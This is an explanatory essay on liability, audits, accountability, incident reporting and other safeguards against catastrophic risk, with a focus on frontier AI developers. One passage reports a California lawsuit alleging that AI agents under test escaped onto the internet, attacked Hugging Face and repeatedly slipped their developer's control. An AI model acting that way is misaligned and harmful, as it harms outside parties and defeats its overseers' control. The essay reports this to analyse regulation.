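A firm with 40 tokens couldn't fully compensate a victim who lost 50, yet students were about as careful in those rounds. This isn't evidence against the judgment-proof problem, because with nearly 40 tokens at stake, each token spent on safety still saved the firm about 1.6 on average. Under strict liability, a selfish firm would stop paying for safety only if it had fewer than 25 tokens. The harm was never more than about 1.4 times the firm's money, so the experiment can't show how people behave when the harm is a hundred times larger.

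### The nuclear insurance pool

Nuclear power is the main example of an industry that lawmakers have insured against catastrophe. In the 1950s American companies were unwilling to build reactors if one accident could bankrupt them, and private insurers wouldn't cover the worst cases. In 1957 Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act, which guarantees some compensation to victims but limits what the industry must pay.

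Under the current version, the operator of a large reactor site buys $500 million of private insurance. If an accident costs more, the owners of all the roughly 95 large American reactors share the bill, up to about $166 million per reactor. Together, the insurance and the owners' payments would cover about $16 billion, and Congress would have to decide who pays for anything beyond that. No accident has yet cost enough for the owners to have to share the bill.

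The pool is a good way to raise money for victims, since it doesn't depend on one company's assets, but it does less to make that company careful. After a $16 billion accident, the owner of the damaged reactor would pay the same $166 million as the owner of any other reactor, or about 1% of the total. The owner would also lose a reactor worth billions, which is probably a stronger reason to be careful. Sharing the bill also gives owners a reason to worry about one another's safety. Researchers can't measure the effect of the cap as they did with the banks, because the cap has covered the whole American industry from the start.

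Removing the cap on liability wouldn't necessarily help, because a company still can't pay more than its assets are worth. Japanese law put no limit on what TEPCO would owe after an accident, yet TEPCO put off building a seawall. It then couldn't pay the claims from the Fukushima disaster without government money.

At $10 million a life, an accident that killed a million people would do $10 trillion of harm, more than 600 times what the nuclear pool could pay. Damages can't deter a company from risking human extinction, however rich it is, because nobody would be left to sue or collect the money. The founders would still want to stay alive, but that may not be enough to deter them if they expect to gain much more from AI than other people do.

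### Charging for the disaster that didn't happen

In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), the legal scholar Gabriel Weil proposes that if a company couldn't pay for a catastrophe, courts could charge it for the risk earlier, when its AI causes a smaller accident that could easily have been much worse. The charge would take the form of punitive damages, which a defendant pays on top of compensation for the actual harm.

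Suppose an AI system has a probability r of causing a catastrophe that does harm H, and a larger probability q of causing a near miss that a court can deal with. To make the company count the catastrophe in full, the punitive damages D for a near miss should satisfy

q × D = r × H, or equivalently D = rH/q

If the catastrophe would do $10 trillion of harm and has a 1 in 10,000 chance of happening, the expected harm is $1 billion. If a near miss has a 1% chance, the company should pay $100 billion when one happens. Its expected payment would then also be $1 billion, and it would gain by spending up to $500 million on a precaution that halved both risks.

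The proposal's main weakness is that few companies could pay $100 billion, so the judgment-proof problem returns. By the same arithmetic, if the chance of extinction were one in a million and the chance of a near miss were the same, the bill would be $8 trillion. Weil would therefore require developers to carry insurance in proportion to the danger, which would give insurers a reason to check developers' precautions, although insurers' money is limited too.

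A court would also have to estimate r. Fouchier and his critics disagreed about the risk of one kind of experiment by a factor of millions, and a similar disagreement about r would put the correct penalty anywhere from trivial to ruinous. The near miss must also have the same causes as the catastrophe. Otherwise a company could save money by preventing or hiding small accidents while leaving the larger danger in place. And if the first serious failure is the catastrophe, the company will never pay the penalty.

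Current American law would block most of this. Courts usually reserve punitive damages for malicious or reckless conduct, a requirement Weil wants to drop. The Supreme Court has also said that punitive damages should rarely be ten or more times the compensation. For a near miss that did $50 million of damage, punitive damages would therefore normally stay below $500 million, about half a percent of the amount given by the formula.

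Still, the proposal has one advantage over ordinary damages, because it would give a company a financial reason to take a warning seriously before anyone had died. Even a penalty far below the ideal would make the company more careful, unless it responded mainly by concealing accidents.

### Who pays for AI accidents now

No country has adopted anything like Weil's plan. The European Commission withdrew a proposed law on AI liability in 2025. The EU's revised product liability rules cover products sold after December 9, 2026. They treat software as a product, so people injured by defective AI won't have to prove that its maker was careless. American courts mostly apply the same negligence and product liability law to AI companies as to other companies.

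Insurers, meanwhile, are trying to avoid the risk. Rosanes (2026) reports in *ISO's generative AI exclusion is already on thousands of CGL policies* that a standard clause excluding generative AI has spread quickly through the general liability insurance that most businesses carry. Lucas (2026) reports in *Why your clients probably aren’t covered for AI* that similar exclusions are appearing in policies that cover professional mistakes. The head of Marsh, a large insurance broker, warned that broad exclusions could create "real confusion and uncertainty" (Saini, 2026, *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says*).

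These exclusions mainly affect businesses that use AI. A business without cover has more to lose and may be more careful, at least for losses up to the value of its assets. But its victims may go unpaid, and no insurer will check its precautions or charge it more for taking risks.

A frontier AI developer is far richer than a Texas well driller, so damages should make it careful about ordinary harm, but for the largest disasters it is as judgment-proof as the chemical firm in the example. Anthropic warned investors that a catastrophic AI incident could cost more than insurers are able to cover, according to *Anthropic's IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big* (Sellers, 2026). The company's insurance hadn't fully paid for a $1.5 billion copyright settlement.

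### California against OpenAI

States have begun to sue AI developers. In June 2026 Florida became the first to sue OpenAI, over harm that ChatGPT allegedly did to its users (SiliconANGLE, *Florida AG sues OpenAI and Sam Altman*, 2026). California's suit, filed on November 16, is more relevant to risks borne by strangers because the alleged victims included people who had never dealt with the company.

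In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing got onto the internet and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, for about two and a half days. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI removed safeguards from models it knew were dangerous, tested them without proper oversight and learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it. It also alleges that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. No court has ruled on any of this yet.

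California calls the attack "entirely foreseeable," which matters because courts rarely blame a company for harm it couldn't have expected. TEPCO's executives won their appeal on this point. A rule that punishes only foreseeable harm can discourage companies from looking for dangers, because looking creates evidence that they knew. Strict liability avoids this problem because the company pays whether or not it looked. Johnson (2026) reports in *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* that California also accuses OpenAI of withholding information about other incidents. If true, this is the kind of concealment that would undermine Weil's plan.

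The state is asking for civil penalties, an injunction and an end to the alleged danger, but not damages, so the suit wouldn't compensate Hugging Face. The penalties are $2,500 per violation for each of two defendants, and the state also wants OpenAI to give up money it gained unlawfully, according to Headwaters Wire's *California sues OpenAI, alleging its AI agents escaped testing and attacked websites* (2026). The total penalty depends on what counts as a violation. It would be $400,000 if each of 80 losses of control counts once, $88 million if each of the roughly 17,600 hostile actions against Hugging Face counts, and $5 billion if the court decides that OpenAI misled a million customers and counts each of them.

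The attack resembles the near misses Weil has in mind, since it did limited damage but a more capable model might have done much more. But none of these sums depends on how bad the attack could have been. An injunction may matter more than the penalties, because a judge could order OpenAI to change how it tests its models before they do more harm than any company could pay for.

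## Audits, accountability, votes and powers to stop

California sued OpenAI only after OpenAI's agents had attacked another company. Other safeguards can change a risky decision before it does any harm, even at a company that couldn't pay for the damage. Researchers have tested one of these safeguards in a field experiment with 473 factories, but the evidence for others comes from a handful of cases.

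### Having to answer for a decision

People may gamble more carefully with someone else's money if they expect to have to justify their decisions to others. This expectation is called *accountability*. Those others may judge either the reasoning behind a decision or its outcome.

Pollmann, Potters and Trautmann (2014), in *Risk taking by agents*, tested this with 244 people and almost the same investment task that Füllbrunn and Luhan used. Each investor had 100 points, worth one euro, and chose how many to put at risk. Some people invested for themselves. Others invested for a stranger and had no stake in the result. In two further versions, the stranger could reward the investor with up to 100 points, either before or after learning how the investment had turned out. The expected returns that Pollmann and colleagues report imply these averages for the first of five rounds:

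| Whose money, and who judged | Share invested |
|---|---|
| Investor's own | 54% |
| A stranger's, no reward possible | 70% |
| A stranger's, reward based on the decision alone | 50% |
| A stranger's, reward after the result | 57% |

Investors took no extra risk for strangers who could reward them, but by the fifth round the extra risk had also disappeared without any accountability. Only the investors whom strangers judged before the result stayed unusually careful, taking less risk than people did with their own money. Because the investment was profitable on average, accountability in the first round cut a stranger's expected profit from about 12 points to about 8 when the stranger judged only the decision, and to about 9.5 when the stranger also knew the result. This accountability also went beyond a chance to explain a decision, because the reward paid investors for pleasing the stranger.

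*Reining in Excessive Risk Taking by Executives* (Lefebvre and Vieider, 2012) is a closer test of shifting risk. In Lyon, 78 students ran imaginary companies for 15 rounds. In each round, a student chose between a steady investment and a volatile one with a lower average return. Always choosing the steady one would have left the company worth almost 30 percentage points more on average. Five other students owned shares in the company and gained or lost with it. The student in charge received stock options, which pay out if the share price rises and cost the holder nothing if it falls, so in the earlier arithmetic, g was positive and s was zero.

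Students whose decisions stayed anonymous chose the volatile investment, a bad gamble, 49% of the time. Among other students, knowing they had a one-in-six chance of having to explain their choices to the shareholders in person reduced this to 34%, a drop of almost a third. The shareholders could ask questions and then vote on the student's performance, but the vote had no consequences.

This is good evidence that accountability can restrain people who profit from other people's risks, though accountability didn't come close to removing the temptation. It may also work less well outside the laboratory. The students would have had to face everyone who lost money because of them, whereas a developer whose model harms a million people will meet very few of those people.

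### Judging the reasoning or the result

When disasters are rare, results are a poor guide to how well a manager decided, because a reckless manager can easily go years without an accident. Superiors who look only at results will usually promote that manager, and may fire a careful one who was unlucky.

*Accounting for the effects of accountability* (Lerner and Tetlock, 1999) concluded from a large body of experiments that people generally decide better when others will judge their reasoning. *Process Versus Outcome Accountability* (Patil, Vieider and Tetlock, 2014) reviews two explanations. The first is that fear of a bad result can make people tense and rigid, while knowing that a sound method will protect them lets them think. The second is that telling people to get the right answer doesn't show them how to find it.

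However, Philip Tetlock told Government Executive (2017) that most forms of accountability don't improve judgment. For it to help, people have to respect the audience, not know its views, and feel no pressure to defend what they have already said or done. Otherwise they tend to put their effort into defending themselves. A company that has already announced a release date and promised investors the revenue doesn't meet the last condition.

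Later experiments have also been less encouraging. De Langhe, van Osselaer and Wierenga (2011), in *The effects of process and outcome accountability on judgment process and performance*, found that judging people on their reasoning helped with simple tasks but lost its advantage in complex ones, where the meaning of one clue depends on another. Hoffmann, Gaissmaier and von Helversen (2023) stated their result in their title, *Justifying the judgment process affects neither judgment accuracy, nor strategy use*.

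In *Third-party decision-making under risk as a function of prior gains and losses*, Losecaat Vermeer, Boksem and Sanfey had 115 students accept or refuse gambles just after winning or losing €1.20 in an unrelated task. Students gambled more after a loss, although the loss had no bearing on whether the next gamble was a good one. This tendency was weakest among students who played for another person and expected to be judged only on the final payout. It was stronger among those who also had to answer for the reasoning behind their choices. That accountability brought their decisions closer to those people make with their own money.

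Patil and colleagues raise a more basic objection. In most of the experiments, people didn't know what their judges considered good reasoning, so they had to think of every objection in advance. Employees usually do know, so they can follow the approved procedure, even a bad one, and say afterwards that they did everything required. *Do the Right Thing*, an experiment with advertising agency staff, found that having to justify a choice could lead people to stress information their professional group would accept rather than the most accurate information.

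Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues (2024) warn in *From Principles to Rules* that detailed rules for frontier AI developers could soon go out of date and encourage box-ticking. They recommend starting with broad principles and close supervision, then adding rules as regulators learn more. Their plan depends on regulators who can tell good safety work from bad, but they assume that regulators have limited expertise and access to information.

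California's frontier AI law, in force since January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and to follow it. Because developers write their own plans, they can make compliance easy by keeping them vague. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to test them and to assess and reduce the risks. This gives regulators who can recognize a poor effort more room to reject it.

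### Who picks the auditor

A company that reports on its own dangers has a reason to understate them. So does an outside auditor if the company chooses and pays it, as companies do in most industries.

In 1996 the High Court of the Indian state of Gujarat ordered highly polluting plants to submit a yearly audit by an outside specialist. The regulator recertified audit teams every two years, no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and an auditor who filed false reports could lose its certificate. But plants paid only about 24,000 rupees for an audit, while taking and analyzing the samples at a typical textile plant cost about 40,000, so some auditors were probably not taking them. According to a teaching case from Harvard Kennedy School (2016), manufacturers complained that the regulator had never done anything with the reports. In 2010 the court ordered the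 regulator to use them.

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator to change the audit system for about half of 473 plants over two years. They randomly assigned each of these plants an auditor. A central fund paid the auditors a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and a small profit. Engineers from independent colleges made unannounced visits to repeat 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks. In the second year, pay also depended on accuracy. The half of auditors whose readings best matched the engineers' received 52,500 rupees per audit, and the worst quarter received 35,000.

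| | Plant chose and paid the auditor | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Readings reported as within the legal limit | 83% | 68% |
| Readings falsely reported as within the limit | 29% | About 6% |

Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time and reported higher pollution under the new one. The change in incentives therefore mattered more than the honesty of particular auditors.

Plants under the new system also polluted less. About six months after the last audits, their average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower than the comparison group's, mainly because their wastewater was cleaner. A few extremely dirty plants in the comparison group explain part of this difference, and the effect falls to between 0.11 and 0.14 when the highest readings are capped. The share of readings within the legal limit barely rose. The dirtiest plants made most of the cuts, probably because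 the regulator reserved its harshest penalties for plants far above the limit.

Duflo and colleagues tested the four changes as a package, so the experiment can't show how much each one contributed. They argue that the changes depend on one another, since a randomly assigned auditor whose work nobody rechecks can still take a bribe. Reported pollution jumped by about a quarter of a standard deviation when the bonus for accuracy began, which suggests the bonus had an effect of its own.

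More frequent checks did much less. In a separate Gujarat experiment, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2018), in *The Value of Regulatory Discretion*, doubled the rate of government inspections by adding visits at random, and plants complied only slightly more. When the regulator chose which plants to visit, it inspected half of them less than once a year and some of the dirtiest up to ten times. Duflo and colleagues estimate that these targeted visits cut pollution three times as much as the same number of random ones. Random inspections waste the regulator's knowledge of where the danger is, even though assigning auditors at random protects their independence.

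In 2015, Gujarat's regulator made random assignment of auditors part of its rules (J-PAL, *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*). The reform also requires someone to double-check the auditors' work (J-PAL, *Gujarat adopts reforms after impact study shows they reduce pollution*).

### Outside evaluators at AI companies

Frontier developers don't work under an audit system like Gujarat's. METR could review Anthropic's risk claims because the company chose to give it access to internal evidence. The EU's code of practice, which developers can follow to show that they comply with the AI Act, calls for independent outside evaluators in many cases but lets developers choose them. California requires large developers to disclose how far they used outside evaluators but doesn't require them to use any.

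Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) goes further, outlining legislation that includes mandatory risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators who work inside the labs. These evaluators would see much more than visitors do, but they might also come to share the lab's outlook. Duflo and colleagues cite psychologists who think auditors can't remain impartial once they are deeply involved in a client's interests. Gujarat's three-year limit was meant to prevent this, and regulators could rotate AI evaluators in the same way.

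A draft AI safety bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress became public in October 2026. Safety advocates called it weaker than the main bill already before Congress, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026). The draft would not require evaluators to have a license, and it would override some state laws. Anthropic said the wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and would be rewritten. The complaint about the missing license is reasonable, but who picked and paid the evaluators, and whether anyone repeated their tests, would matter more. Gujarat's auditors all had certificates, and 29% of the readings were still falsely reported as legal.

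The way regulators are paid can also affect how well they test. *Both Eyes Open* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2023) presents a mathematical model of a market in which AI companies must hire private regulators. A government might offer these regulators a bounty for each unsafe company they catch. But in the model, companies see how good a regulator's tests are before deciding how careful to be. If the tests are good, companies work safely, the regulator catches nobody, and it earns nothing from its investment in better tests. The paper recommends paying regulators unless the government finds that they missed something they should have caught.

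That arrangement rewards prevention, but only if the government can discover what a private regulator missed. In Gujarat, engineers could measure the wastewater again two weeks later, but if an evaluator misses a dangerous ability in an AI model, the first sign may be a disaster. In the model of this arrangement, generous payments can also slow companies down even when the technology isn't very dangerous.

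### Reporting mistakes without punishment

Auditors mostly see what a company shows them, but its staff may know about mistakes that nobody else has noticed. In December 1974, an airliner approaching Dulles airport near Washington flew into a mountain, killing all 92 people aboard. About six weeks earlier, a crew from another airline had misunderstood the same approach in the same way and narrowly missed the ground. Their airline warned its own pilots, but the warning never reached the crew that crashed.

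Since 1976, American pilots and air traffic controllers have been able to report mistakes confidentially to NASA, which has no power to punish them. NASA removes the names before sharing what it learns. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) can punish them, but it generally waives the penalty for an unintentional violation if the person reported it within ten days. The protection doesn't cover crimes or accidents.

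Protecting people who report seems to produce more reports. Denmark gave air traffic controllers confidentiality and protection from punishment in 2001, and reports rose from about 15 a year to more than 900. It's much harder to show that reporting prevented crashes, because airlines improved their aircraft and training over the same decades.

Separating reporting from punishment may also help people learn from dangerous incidents. In flight simulator experiments, novice pilots who answered to superiors were less likely to think about what they could have done differently after such an incident, and so learned less. An analysis of real pilots' reports gave similar results.

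California's law requires frontier developers to report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. It also protects employees who warn about catastrophic risks. The AI Act requires developers of the most powerful models to report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office. Both laws make companies report to governments that can penalize them, which gives the companies a reason to interpret "serious" narrowly. A confidential channel for engineers, run by a body with no power to punish, would be closer to the aviation system. It would also need limits, or developers could use it to escape responsibility for reckless tests.

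### Someone else who can stop the work

Knowing that a project is dangerous doesn't help if nobody is willing to stop it. People who have spent years on a project are poor judges of when to abandon it, especially if they would lose money or status by stopping.

Large medical trials often have an independent committee review the early results, which the researchers don't see. In the 1980s, many doctors prescribed encainide and flecainide to patients with irregular heartbeats after a heart attack, assuming that a steadier heartbeat would save lives. When researchers ran a large trial, its committee saw that patients taking the drugs were dying more often. Of 730 patients on the drugs, 56 had died, compared with 22 of 725 on a placebo. The trial stopped giving both drugs in 1989, well before its planned end.

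The committee had no stake in the drugs and could compare the results with limits set in advance. This case is convincing, but nobody has randomly assigned some trials to have a committee and others to go without one. Stopping early also has a drawback, because early results can exaggerate an effect and no further data are collected to correct the error.

The power to stop a company is much less useful when the checker depends on that company. The FAA let Boeing employees approve many parts of the 737 MAX on its behalf. According to congressional investigators, 39% of respondents who did this work reported signs of undue pressure in a 2016 internal Boeing survey, and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it. After the plane's second crash, in March 2019, the FAA let it keep flying for three days while regulators in China, Europe and elsewhere grounded it.

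Under the AI Act, the European Commission can order a developer to restrict or withdraw a general-purpose model. The American government had to rely on export controls when it made Anthropic withdraw two models in June 2026. Amodei's outline would let the government block risky training. Anthropic's narrower draft bill would have let the government block a model only if it showed a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk.

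A test that strict protects companies from officials who panic or favor a competitor. But it would not have helped at Fukushima, where nobody in 2008 could have shown that a giant tsunami was imminent. The government would also need evidence held by the developer. A better rule might set the warning signs in advance, as medical committees do, and require work to pause when one appears, even if nobody can prove that a catastrophe is near.

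### Asking the people at risk

An auditor can check whether a company meets a standard, but not whether the people exposed to the risk would accept that risk. Binding votes protected later players in the intergenerational games, but the voters were the people creating the risk, and they gave up little by holding back. Some governments, however, have let the people at risk decide.

A nuclear facility in Finland needs the consent of the municipality where it will stand. In 2000 the council of Eurajoki, which already had two reactors, voted 20 to 7 to accept a permanent store for nuclear waste. Voters in the Swiss canton of Nidwalden used the canton's veto to reject a waste store in 1995 and again in 2002. Swiss lawmakers then took away the cantons' veto, which shows that a local right to refuse can be lost after it is used.

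Paying people to bear a risk does not replace asking whether they accept it. In 1993 the economists Bruno Frey and Felix Oberholzer-Gee surveyed residents of the Swiss village that might host the nuclear waste store, and about 51% said they would accept it. When the economists added a yearly payment to the offer, support fell to about 25%. In the earlier arithmetic, a payment of 30 made everyone better off on average, but real people might still turn it down.

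Governments can also use a *citizens' assembly*, a group of randomly chosen people who study a question before voting on it. In 2017 the South Korean government stopped work on two partly built reactors for three months while 471 citizens considered whether to finish them. Support for finishing rose from 37% to 59.5%, and the government followed their decision. The pause cost about 100 billion won. The citizens came from all over the country, so most lived far from the reactors and would bear little of the risk.

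Governments can ignore assemblies that only advise them. President Macron promised to pass on the climate proposals of 150 French citizens "without filter," but his government weakened or dropped many of them. The citizens gave the government's response an average mark of 3.3 out of 10.

These cases show that ordinary people can reach a decision on a complicated risk, and that they don't automatically refuse it. There are too few cases to show that the decisions were better. No country has given the public a binding vote on advanced AI. Belgium asked 60 randomly chosen citizens about AI in 2024, but only for advice. An AI catastrophe could also reach people everywhere, not just in one host village, so an assembly in one country would leave out most of the people at risk.

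### Slowing down together

A careful company can still lose to a reckless rival, so some safeguards try to slow everyone at once. Past treaties suggest what this requires. In 1987 governments agreed to phase out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer and to restrict trade with countries that stayed out. They have since eliminated nearly all production, though affordable substitutes made the sacrifice small. The 1972 treaty against biological weapons had no inspections, and the Soviet Union secretly expanded its program after signing. These treaties differ in many ways, but a promise to slow down will probably fail if rivals can't check it.

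Amodei's outline includes a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a developer uses a much stronger model to help build the next one. A law would impose the same wait on every American company, so none would fall behind another by waiting. Foreign developers could use the time to catch up, and patients or businesses that would benefit from a better model would have to wait for it.

Companies that agreed on such a wait by themselves might break antitrust law, which limits agreements between competitors. Competitors who agree to go slowly may be protecting their profits, and the work they delay can include safety work. In 1969 the American government accused carmakers of conspiring to delay pollution controls, and the companies settled. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million for agreeing not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust better than the law required.

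In September 2026, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that their leaders' public support for a slowdown amounted to an illegal agreement. Amodei had asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks, while Altman had said that safety work did not have to wait for one, according to AP's *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* (2026). In the US Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026), most of the antitrust experts who answered the group's question opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators.

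A pace set by law avoids much of this problem, because companies then obey a rule instead of making a deal. American courts also generally protect competitors who jointly lobby for a law. But this approach risks regulatory capture, since large developers could ask for rules that smaller rivals can't afford to follow.

The table starts with the safeguard that has the best evidence.

| Distortion | Safeguard | Strength of evidence |
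|---|---|---|
| Auditors understate danger to please the companies that pay them | Random assignment, central pay and rechecks | Strong for factory pollution, from a large field experiment; untested for AI |
| Deciders gamble because others bear the loss | Having to explain the decision to those who bear it | Moderate; a small experiment cut bad gambles by almost a third |
| Insiders keep going despite signs of harm | An independent committee or regulator that can stop the work | Moderate; clear cases in medicine, and clear failures when the checker isn't independent |
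| Staff hide mistakes to avoid punishment | Confidential reporting to a body that can't punish | Good for more reports; weak for fewer accidents |
| Superiors reward luck and punish bad luck | Judging the reasoning instead of the result | Mixed; it helps in simple tasks and can become a ritual |
| Deciders impose risks that people wouldn't accept | Binding local votes and citizens' assemblies | Weak outside the laboratory; a few cases, with no measure of whether decisions improved |
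| Rivals push one another to hurry | A pace set by law or a treaty that others can verify | Weak; a few treaties that differ in many ways |
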